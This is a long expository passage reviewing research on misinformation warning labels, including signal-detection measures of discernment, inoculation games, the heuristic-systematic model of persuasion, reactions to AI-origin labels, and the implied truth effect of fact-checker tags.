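| No label | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Label A | 60% | 21% | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| Label B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Label A only makes readers more doubtful. They accept fewer false posts but also fewer true ones, and d' hardly changes. With label B, they reject more false posts and accept just as many true ones, so their discernment improves. The value of c also rises a little under label B, because readers accept fewer posts overall.

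In a study that used only false posts, acceptance would fall to 21% with label A and 20% with label B, a difference too small to detect without an enormous sample. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends measuring how well people distinguish true content from false.

Some simpler scores can mislead even when they include true posts. If half the posts are true, someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing both get 50% right. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) raises this problem with counting correct answers. Subtracting the acceptance rate for false posts from the rate for true posts works better but can fail when doubt is strong. If a frightening label cuts acceptance to 40% of true posts and 10% of false ones, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30, which looks like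 worse discernment, but d' is still about 1.03.

The d' measure assumes that impressions of true posts vary as much as impressions of false ones. If they don't, a change in the criterion can look like a change in discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used a method that avoids this assumption. It requires people to rate posts on a scale, say from 1 to 7. The method treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment.

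We can't tell from a change in c why people became more doubtful. A label might make every post seem less true, or it might make readers demand more evidence, and either could produce the same acceptance rates. An average can also hide opposite changes in different people. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views as separate from both discernment and general doubt.

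### How much doubt is too much

Whether more doubt helps depends on how many posts are true. In a feed of 1,000 posts, of which 900 are true, readers without labels would misjudge 300 at the acceptance rates in the table, mostly by rejecting true ones. Label A would raise the number of mistakes to 381, while label B would lower it to 290. If only 100 posts were true, label A would cut the mistakes from 300 to 229, because there would be many more false posts to reject.

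Most people's feeds are probably closer to the first case. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, cites research showing that most people come across more true news than false, and concludes that an intervention that increases doubt about true news would probably do harm overall if many people received it. But some mistakes are more harmful than others. Wrongly believing that the maternity ward has closed could send a woman in labour to a distant hospital, whereas wrongly doubting the library's new hours might waste a Sunday afternoon.

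People also tend to be sceptical before anyone warns them. In *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations on average, a large difference. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude there is more room to improve discernment by raising belief in true news than by lowering belief in false news. Warning labels are poorly suited to raising belief in true news.

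### When readers should follow an origin cue

How much an AI-origin label should change a reader's belief that a post is true depends on how often AI-written posts are false compared with others. Suppose half the posts in a feed are written by AI and half by people, and that 40% of the AI posts and 20% of the human posts are false. Overall, 30% of posts are false, so a reader who knows nothing about a post, including who wrote it, should give it a 70% chance of being true. If every AI post is labeled, she should lower that to 60% for labeled posts and raise it to 80% for the rest. If AI and human posts were false equally often, the labels should not change her estimate.

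The woman in the opening example can combine the tag with her own impression of a post. Learning that AI wrote an average post lowers the odds that it is true from 70:30 to 60:40, which multiplies them by about 0.64. If the tag and her impression are independent pieces of evidence, she should multiply her own odds for each post by the same number. Before any tags appeared, she gave the library post a 70% chance of being true and the ward post 50%, so the tag should lower her estimates to 60% and about 39%. In the version of the example where the tag only made her warier of AI, both estimates fell by twenty points, about twice as much as these error rates justify.

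Following the label correctly doesn't help her tell the two posts apart, since the gap between them only grows from 20 points to 21. The label improves calibration between the groups but not discernment within each group. Even across the whole feed, the gain is small. A reader who relied only on the label, and used it perfectly, would on average give true posts a 71% chance of being true and false posts a 67% chance.

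Missing labels shrink the benefit further. If only half of the AI posts carry the tag, the reader should give an untagged post about a 73% chance of being true instead of 80%. She should trust untagged posts even less if people who post AI-written falsehoods are especially unlikely to disclose that they used AI.

Schemmer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to advice. If people can't detect any pattern in an AI's errors, they do best by always following its advice if it is more accurate on average than they are, and never following it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when people have some way to recognise individual errors.

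### Four patterns to look for

To find out what a label does, an experiment needs true and false posts by AI, true and false posts by people, and a comparison group that sees no labels. The results could show any of these patterns:

| Pattern | Labelled posts | Unlabelled posts | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Readers doubt false posts more, and true posts little or not at all | Readers judge them at least as well as before | d' rises |
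| Uniform doubt | Readers doubt true and false posts alike | Readers doubt these too, or judge them as before | d' stays flat and c rises |
| Redistribution of belief | Readers doubt true and false posts alike | Readers believe true and false posts more | d' stays flat within each group, while c rises for labelled posts and falls for unlabelled ones |
| No effect | Readers judge them as before | Readers judge them as before | d' and c stay flat |

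Redistribution can also count as calibration between labelled and unlabelled posts if the labelled ones are false more often and belief shifts by about the right amount. Experiments rarely settle this, because researchers choose how many true and false posts of each kind to show. If they make half of the AI posts and half of the human posts false, any shift in belief between the two groups is an error within the experiment, even though participants might be applying a sensible rule from the feeds they see every day.

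### The argument that labels only shift reliance on cues

Sceptics about AI-origin labels can build their case from the points above:

1. An AI-origin label tells readers the same thing about every post that carries it, namely that AI made or altered the post.
2. The label therefore can't show which of those posts are true.
3. It can improve discernment among labelled posts only if it leads readers to examine them differently, for example by checking a claim.
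4. Most readers don't do this, and apply a general belief about AI to everything with the label.
5. Labels therefore raise or lower belief in true and false labelled posts together. They change which cue readers rely on without improving their discernment.

The first three premises are hard to deny for text. They are weaker for pictures presented as photographs, because the origin of such a picture is evidence about whether the event it shows happened. They don't apply to veracity labels.

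The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and the experiments on AI labels provide evidence about it. Readers could prove it wrong using only what is on the page. For example, someone who knows that language models sometimes invent quotations might look harder at a quotation in a labelled post and judge the rest as she otherwise would.

Even if all the premises are true, labels can still improve calibration between labelled and unlabelled posts, as they do in the feed where AI posts are false twice as often.

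### The dispute over inoculation

Research on "inoculation" shows how much the choice of measure matters. Researchers expose people to weakened examples of manipulation, hoping they will resist it later. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about fifteen minutes, players pose as producers of fake news and learn six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories.

Basol and colleagues (2020) found that playing the game *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets, but their participants rated 18 false tweets and only three true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of students repeat the experiment with 353 participants, 24 false tweets and eight true ones. All four teams also found that belief in false tweets dropped, by an average of 0.58 standard deviations among people who played the game. But belief in true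 tweets fell by 0.51 standard deviations, and players were no better at telling true tweets from false ones than people who had played *Tetris*.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. In the data from Basol and colleagues, discernment, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.75 after it. That difference could easily be chance, but players became clearly more inclined to call everything false. In the largest sample, of 13,564 people, discernment rose slightly. Seabrooke and colleagues discount that result because the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported and most people already believed them.

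A study of 1,002 people in India found a much bigger gain in discernment, of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same headlines before the game and the same different set afterward, so the later headlines may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant gain. However, their sample was small and each test included only two true headlines, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

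Analyses that pool many experiments also disagree. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discernment, but they made people apply a stricter criterion. Financial incentives improved discernment without changing the criterion, which suggests some participants could already tell true from false but had not been trying hard.

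Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment without making participants more sceptical of everything. The two analyses both used signal detection theory, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

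The choice of experiments may matter more. Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues analysed only their own research group's studies, so a flaw shared by those studies would affect the pooled result however many people took part. For example, if the false items had unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news. The analysis still raised Stafford's estimate of how likely inoculation is to work.

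Some of inoculation's proponents have changed the games in response to the criticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises. In one experiment with 2,558 people, players who did the exercises improved their discernment by 0.06 standard deviations, according to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, while those who only played the game showed no clear improvement. The gain was very small, but it came from practice at telling items apart, which a warning alone doesn't provide.

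A wider analysis that includes labels is under way. Its preregistration, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), sets out a plan to calculate d' and c from the raw data of many experiments. By June 2025 the researchers had assembled 13 experiments, some on veracity labels. In a talk that month, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) said it was not yet clear whether such interventions improve discernment or only make people more sceptical. They do not appear to have published final results as of early December 2026.

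## How people judge credibility from surface cues

Sceptics about AI-origin labels assume that most readers judge every labelled post by a general belief about AI, without examining the post more closely. Psychologists have long studied when people judge messages this way, and their most useful theory for thinking about labels is the heuristic-systematic model, which the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken began developing in the 1970s.

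*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes two ways of judging a message. Systematic processing means examining the content carefully. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness", to a cue that is easy to notice. A woman who believes the maternity ward story because a doctor shared it is using a heuristic, while one who looks for the decision in the council's minutes is processing the story systematically. Chaiken used a heuristic as a child in 1960, when she preferred Kennedy to Nixon for his looks while the adults compared policies.

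### When people stop thinking

According to the model's least-effort principle, people prefer the easier way of judging, all else being equal. But they also want to be confident enough in their judgement, and Chaiken calls the confidence they want the sufficiency threshold. If cues and simple rules don't get them to the threshold, they examine the content until they reach it or run out of time or ability.

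Suppose the woman in the opening example is pregnant and wants to be 95% sure whether the ward story is true. Her neighbour has no stake in it and is happy with 60%. Both see that thousands of people have shared the post, and this makes each of them 65% sure that it is true. That is enough for the neighbour, who scrolls on. The woman is still 30 points short, so she goes to the council's website.

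An AI label could make people think more by lowering their confidence. If the label made the neighbour only 55% sure that the story is true, he would be below his threshold and might read the post again. But the label could also make him think less. If he is convinced that AI makes things up, the label might make him 80% sure that the story is false, and he would dismiss it without reading to the end.

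A rule can influence a reader's judgement only if the reader already knows it, something brings it to mind, and it seems to apply. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no rule about AI. A chatbot user may miss the label that would bring such a rule to mind, or may see the label and decide that AI's mistakes don't matter for something as simple as library opening hours.

People can also use a rule without realising it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment from 2003 in which liberal students read about a generous job-training programme. On average they supported it, but those who had heard that Democrats opposed it were more likely to oppose it too. The students thought the party's position had influenced other people much more than themselves. Asking readers whether a label affected them is therefore a poor way to measure its effect.

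### Likeable and unlikeable administrators

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested whether people rely less on cues when they have a reason to care. In the first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to three terms a year. The administrator either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature, and gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

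| Students expected to discuss | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

*Average change in opinion towards the administrator's view, in points on a 15-point scale.*

Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after reading six of an administrator's arguments than after reading two, and the administrator's likeability made no clear difference. The other students moved 2.59 points towards the administrator's view when the administrator was likeable and 1.18 points when the administrator was unlikeable. The number of arguments made no clear difference to them. About ten days later, their shift towards the likeable administrator's view had shrunk to 1.65 points, while the opinions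 of the students who had expected a discussion had not clearly changed over the same period.

This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. If involvement changes what people rely on, the number of arguments should matter more to involved students than to uninvolved ones, and likeability should matter less. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant. If involvement made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least that large about a quarter of the time.

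The second experiment did find a significant difference. Eighty students in Toronto read either one argument from a likeable administrator or five from an unlikeable one, in favour of a change that would happen in 1981 or not until 1985. Students who thought the change was far off were more persuaded by the likeable administrator with one argument (4.68 points versus 2.18). Those who thought it was soon tended to be more persuaded by the unlikeable administrator with five (3.73 points versus 2.78), although this difference was not significant by itself. Because Chaiken varied likeability and the number of arguments together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

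The number of arguments is also an imperfect measure of content, because readers can see that a message is long without following it. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) cites a study in which people who seemed to be using simple rules agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. It is also unclear which rule Chaiken's uninvolved students used, because they saw the likeable administrator as more expert too, and their opinions were more closely related to how expert he seemed than to how attractive he seemed.

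Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite two earlier experiments in which a source's credibility had more influence on people who were less involved in the issue.

### Three ways a cue and the content combine

*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, 1994) reports a better test, which varied the quality of the arguments. Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some believed that they were in a small group whose opinions would count heavily and that the machine would be sold in their area, while others believed that they were in a large group whose individual opinions were unimportant and that it would be sold elsewhere. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were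 strong, weak or a mixture that was hard to judge. Together, these variations made twelve versions of the experiment.

When the task seemed unimportant, participants liked the machine more if the description came from *Consumer Reports*, whatever the quality of its arguments. When the task seemed important, the source and the arguments combined in one of three ways:

- **Attenuation:** If the arguments clearly contradicted the source's reputation, as when *Consumer Reports* offered weak ones, only the arguments affected people's opinions.
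- **Additivity:** If the source and the arguments pointed the same way, each had its own effect.
- **Bias:** If the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced what people thought about them, so a mixed description seemed better when it came from *Consumer Reports*. The source also affected opinions directly.

Suppose a reader who distrusts AI sees posts labelled as AI-generated. Attenuation would mean that she finds a library's new hours on its own website and believes the post about them despite the label. Additivity would mean that she spots a wrong hospital name in a post about a ward and doubts the post even more because of the label. The label could also bias how she interprets the content. If the ward post quotes an unnamed councillor, she might take this as a sign of invention by AI but as ordinary caution in a post by a person. She would find this bias hard to notice because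 she really has read the post carefully.

There is other evidence that cues can bias careful thought. In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), researchers put students in a happy or sad mood, then had them read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' opinions more than the happy students', and it also biased the sad students' thoughts about the message.

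None of these experiments measured whether people ended up believing the truth. In this research, a strong argument is one that people find convincing when they think about it, so a skilful lie can count as strong. The false ward post might include a plausible budget figure and a closing date. Reading it carefully would help only if the details contradicted each other or something the reader knew, or if they led her to an outside source.

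### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a similar theory, the elaboration likelihood model, at about the same time. People who think hard about the arguments take what they call the central route to an opinion, while others take the peripheral route. *Central and Peripheral Routes* reports an advertising experiment in which the quality of the arguments mattered more to involved participants and celebrity endorsers mattered more to uninvolved ones. The peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing because, as Wood and colleagues note, it includes conditioning, such as liking a product because its adverts play pleasant music. Petty and Cacioppo also expect cues to matter less as people think more, whereas Chaiken allows cues and arguments to have a strong influence at once. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature can play different roles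 depending on how much someone is already thinking. An AI label could be a shortcut for a hurried reader, a reason to look closer for an undecided one, and a piece of evidence for one who is examining a supposed news photograph.

### Opposite beliefs about machines

Neither theory predicts whether an AI label will raise or lower trust, because that depends on what readers believe about AI. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described one such belief, the machine heuristic, which is the rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate. It is part of his MAIN model (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability), which explains how features of technology affect credibility. Agency concerns who or what seems to be the source, so an AI label is an agency cue. Sundar argued that a machine as the source can trigger the heuristic.

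The idea came from an experiment that Sundar and Clifford Nass published in 2001. Waddell (2025) recounts in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that participants rated news as higher in quality, but not more credible, when they thought a computer rather than an editor had selected it. The result is about selecting news, not writing it. A program that picks stories from a newspaper has no political interests of its own and can't add false facts to the stories, but a language model that writes a story can invent a quotation.

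In experiments on algorithm aversion that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily. But in experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Those participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

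An AI label on a post can trigger algorithm aversion only in readers who remember an AI making a mistake, because the label itself doesn't show them one. Many people do remember one, such as a chatbot giving them a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Others have used AI every day for work and found it reliable. Some may trust AI to report football scores but not to explain why a hospital is closing.

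In earlier studies that Waddell reviews, naming a machine as the author of a news story sometimes raised readers' ratings, sometimes lowered them and sometimes made no difference. One reason may be that readers react to the same label in opposite ways. If a label raises trust by ten points among half of its readers and lowers it by ten among the other half, the average change is zero. A label can also affect one kind of judgement and not another. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026), an experiment with 617 participants, labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust.

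### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory that allows a label to raise trust, lower it or do nothing could explain almost any result after the fact. The rules for combining cues and content add more flexibility, because they can explain why careful readers ignore the label (attenuation) or why they follow it (additivity or bias).

Additivity implies that cues should still influence people who are thinking carefully, but in most experiments they didn't. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes how Chaiken and colleagues explained these results in 1989. They said the experiments were a weak test because half of the conditions paired a good source with weak arguments or a poor source with strong ones. Careful reading would override the cue in those conditions, making any effect in the others harder to see.

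This also implied that the additive effect should appear when the source and the arguments agree, so it could be tested and was not just an excuse. A 1991 experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken and the later answering machine experiment both found the effect. Researchers can therefore use the theory to make predictions that could prove wrong, provided that they decide in advance which way each cue will push people's judgments and which messages are ambiguous. They should also measure the rule they think people are using. Waddell notes that most studies that attribute their results to the machine heuristic never test whether it was responsible.

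One study found that the strength of arguments matters more to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a partly successful replication with 2,365 participants. They found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger among those who enjoyed thinking. This doesn't refute Chaiken's claim about involvement, because a lasting trait isn't the same as having a stake in a particular issue. But it is a reason to doubt that a personality questionnaire could identify the readers whom labels will sway.

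Simple rules can also be accurate. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that they often work as well as complicated reasoning, and sometimes better. In a well-known example, American and German students judged whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. The Germans did better, although they knew less about American cities. Many had heard only of San Diego and correctly guessed that the city they recognised was bigger.

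Chaiken's model is compatible with this. People learn to trust experts because experts are usually right, and Chaiken warned only that relying too much on simple rules leads people to accept some bad conclusions and reject some good ones. Trusting posts less when they have an AI label can be reasonable if AI-written posts are false more often, as the earlier example of error rates in a feed showed. But a rule can become outdated. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego in population, so the Germans' rule would now give them the wrong answer. Someone who learned to distrust AI from a chatbot in 2023 might likewise be too suspicious of a much more reliable model today.

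Kruglanski and Thompson make the more basic objection that there is only one process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever they take to be evidence. They call this theory the unimodel. Suppose an environmental scientist says that governments should ban a chemical because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned. Another reasons that an expert's opinion is correct. Both apply an "if–then" rule to a fact, though psychologists would traditionally call only the first listener's reasoning systematic.

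On this view, people's judgments depend on how relevant the evidence seems and how hard it is to use. Both source information and arguments can be short and clear or long and complicated. If experiments use short cues and long arguments, people who aren't trying hard will rely on the cues, and the results will look like evidence of two separate processes.

The dispute between Chaiken's model and the unimodel matters less for labels than it might seem. Both predict that a two-word AI tag will influence people who are barely paying attention, because it is easy to use. A provenance record listing the software and every edit also describes an item's origin, but it takes effort to read. The unimodel therefore implies that the record will mainly influence motivated people. Chaiken's model can accommodate this too, because systematic processing includes thinking carefully about the source.

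### Predictions for an AI label

The heuristic-systematic model makes different predictions for different readers and posts. They can be stated in terms of discernment (d') and response bias (c):

| Reader and post | Predicted effect of the label | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The reader has little time, knowledge or interest | Belief in true and false posts shifts together, up or down depending on the reader's view of AI | c changes and d' stays flat |
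| The reader is motivated and able, and the post contains clear evidence | The label matters only when it agrees with the evidence | d' may rise slightly |
| The reader is motivated, but the evidence in the post is ambiguous | The label influences how the reader interprets the post | c changes, even though the reader takes more care |
| The label prompts the reader to check, and good evidence is available | Belief falls for false posts and holds or rises for true ones | d' rises |

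The second prediction follows from combining attenuation with additivity. Suppose a careful reader distrusts AI. When a true post contains convincing evidence, that evidence contradicts the label, so she ignores the label and believes the post as much as she would have without it. When a false post contains an obvious error, the error and the label agree, so she doubts the post more than she would have otherwise. The label therefore widens the gap between how much she believes the true post and how much she believes the false one. The sceptics overlook this possibility because they assume that a label can improve discernment among labelled posts only by changing how people examine them, whereas this reader would have examined them the same way without it. The gain would probably be small, though, because she already doubts a post with an obvious error.

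Motivated readers should pay more attention to how reliable the label is. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam, according to a poll of either ten people or a thousand. Students who thought the exam would affect them were more persuaded by the larger poll, while those who thought it was ten years away were persuaded equally by both. China's graded labels could provide a similar test. Careful readers should react more strongly to a label saying that a post is AI-generated than to one saying that it is only suspected to be, while hurried readers should react similarly to both.

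People don't always want the truth, and Chaiken later added two other motives to the model: defending what one already believes and making a good impression on others. In another experiment, students thought a poll was more reliable when its result suited their interests. Someone who dislikes the council might therefore remember that AI makes things up when a labelled post praises the council, but forget it when a labelled post accuses the council of closing a maternity ward.

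A label should prompt the most thought when the post doesn't fit what the reader expects from AI. In Maheswaran and Chaiken's experiment, participants with an important task examined the message carefully in any case, but those with an unimportant task did so only when the message's content clashed with the cue. A reader who expects AI to write vaguely might closely examine a labelled post with exact dates and a link to the council's minutes, but might not do the same for a vague post, even if it is true.

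Researchers could test whether a label prompts checking by recording how long people spend on each post and whether they open other pages. Reading time alone isn't enough, because someone can spend an extra minute finding reasons to distrust an ambiguous post that is true. Participants also need a way to check. Many experiments show people a headline and ask for a rating straight away, so even a label that made them want to check could do little to help them tell true headlines from false ones.

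## Warnings that content is false

A veracity label such as "False information" indicates that a post is false, which an AI-origin label does not. A competent fact-checker would put it on the false story about the maternity ward closing and leave it off the true story about the library. Veracity labels should therefore be the most likely to help people believe true posts and doubt false ones.

### Specific labels and general warnings

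In April 2017, Facebook began putting general tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds, in addition to its "Disputed" tags on individual stories. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Most participants rated nine political headlines, six of them false. Some saw a general warning about misleading articles first, and some saw tags on four of the six false headlines.

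Without a warning, an average of 29% of participants rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate. That fell to 19% when the headline carried the tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and to 16% when the tag said "Rated false". Neither tag measurably changed belief in the true headlines, so participants' judgements became more accurate overall.

The general warning helped much less. It lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the warning seems to have made people slightly more doubtful of all the headlines. This makes sense because a general warning, like a chatbot's standing disclaimer, doesn't show which items are wrong.

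The general warning made people believe true headlines less, but not when they also saw the "Rated false" tags, perhaps because they could tell from the tags which headlines to doubt. But the experiment included only three true headlines. One reported Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, which many participants must have already known about, so the results may not apply to unfamiliar news.

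### People who distrust fact-checkers

Labels could be useless if the people who most need them don't trust whoever applies them. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments in which Cameron Martel and David Rand tested this with 14,133 Americans. Ten experiments measured belief in the headlines and eleven measured willingness to share them. The treatment groups saw warnings on most of the false headlines, while the control groups saw no warnings.

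The warnings reduced belief in the labeled false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by about 25%. These are relative reductions, so if 30% of people believed a headline without a label, about 22% would believe it with one. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% for belief and 16.7% for sharing. In a thesis with an earlier version of the analysis, Martel (2023) found that distrust weakened the effect on belief but found no clear evidence that it weakened the effect on sharing.

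Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why warnings from fact-checkers influence even people who say they distrust fact-checkers. Some Republicans may say this mainly to express loyalty to their party. Others may think fact-checkers are competent but biased in choosing which claims to check, so they could still accept a particular verdict. People may also worry about looking foolish if they share something with a warning on it, whatever they believe themselves.

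Alternatively, a warning may prompt readers to look for other signs that a headline is false. This explanation matters most here because it is the only one in which readers use their own judgement more. The percentages are not enough to confirm it, because they cover only false headlines with correct warnings. Readers who obeyed every label without thinking would produce the same result.

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the wider research and concluded that warning labels generally reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, among both Democrats and Republicans. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and on the content.

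### The implied truth effect

A warning on one post can also change what people think of the posts around it. If the ward story carries a "False" label and the library story doesn't, a reader may infer that someone has checked the library story and found nothing wrong. When people believe unlabeled content more because other content is labeled, psychologists call it the implied truth effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that sound reasoning can produce this effect.

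Suppose 70 of the 100 posts in a feed are true. Fact-checkers examine a random half, make no mistakes, and label the 15 false posts they find. Of the 85 unlabelled posts, 70 are true, so a reader should raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post is true from 70% to 82%. If the fact-checkers had examined only two posts, that estimate should barely rise above 70%.

Now suppose they also label the 35 true posts they checked "True". The 50 unlabeled posts are then the ones nobody has checked, and 35 of them are true, which is 70% again. Labeling true posts should therefore eliminate the effect.

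In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues tested for the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines make people more likely to believe headlines without warnings. The 5,271 participants each rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. In the treatment group, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered belief in those headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the untagged headlines by 0.011, with about the same rise for true and false ones. Both effects were small compared with the difference of 0.31 between ratings of true and false headlines, but the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

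The tags also lowered belief about twice as much when a headline favoured the participant's own political side (0.043 versus 0.022). If people rejected unwelcome corrections, the effect would have been smaller for these headlines.

In 2019 the researchers ran a second experiment with 1,568 people who said they would share political content on social media. It used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw the same warnings, and also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline.

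| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

*Share of headlines that participants would consider sharing, from Pennycook and colleagues.*

When people saw only "FALSE" stamps, they became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% in the group that saw both. But the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines. On a platform with such a system, people might share the library's post less because no fact-checker had checked it.

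Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase overall belief in false news if fact-checkers label fewer than about a third of false headlines. Based on the figures from their first experiment, the threshold would be about a quarter. Platforms probably label a far smaller share. But this calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when labels are rare, and the example of the 100 posts suggests that it should shrink. If readers reasoned as in that example, labels would never increase their average belief in false posts. Belief could increase only if readers overestimated how much fact-checkers cover or paid too little attention to the warnings.

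The second experiment may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers told participants that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines and, in the group with only "FALSE" stamps, that headlines found to be true would carry no stamp. Platforms rarely explain their labels so clearly. Clayton and colleagues also looked for the effect and found no clear sign of it, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out one as small as in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment. Some researchers have since looked for a similar effect from AI labels, called the implied authenticity effect, in which unlabelled pictures seem more likely to be real.

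### When the warning is wrong

Fact-checkers sometimes make mistakes, and a mistaken warning can lower belief in something accurate. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. They first studied it in research on eyewitness memory, where people watch an event, read an account of it and then hear that the account may contain errors. People who get this warning can overcorrect and identify fewer true details than people who don't, as Clayton and colleagues explain. Later experiments with political news found a weaker effect. Clayton and colleagues suggest it might also explain why their general warning reduced belief in true headlines.

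The damage depends on how often the labels are wrong, which depends on how many true posts get checked. If an automated system scanned 1,000 posts, 900 of them true, and judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would put warnings on 95 false posts and 45 true ones, so about a third of its warnings would be mistaken. Human fact-checkers avoid much of this problem by investigating only claims that already look doubtful, but they can check far fewer claims than an automated system can.

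Clayton, Pennycook and their colleagues put warnings only on false headlines, so their experiments can't show how readers would respond to warnings put on true ones by mistake. Readers who had learned to follow the labels would presumably follow the mistaken ones too, unless they knew enough about the subject to spot the error.

### Who issues the warning

A veracity label can become a source cue if people judge it by who issued it. In March 2022, Jia and Lee (2024, *Journalistic interventions matter*) asked 1,003 Americans to rate labels from four sources. The ratings, from 1 to 7, combined how effective people thought the labels were with how much confidence they had in them. Labels from fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news organisations 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other social media users 3.88. Fact-checkers' lead over algorithms and users was statistically significant, but their lead over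 news organisations was not. Republicans rated all four lower than Democrats did.

These are opinions about labels, and people may respond differently when they see one on a post. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested this with 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter in May 2023. Each participant saw four true posts and four false ones. The false posts carried either no warning or one from fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool, depending on the participant's group.

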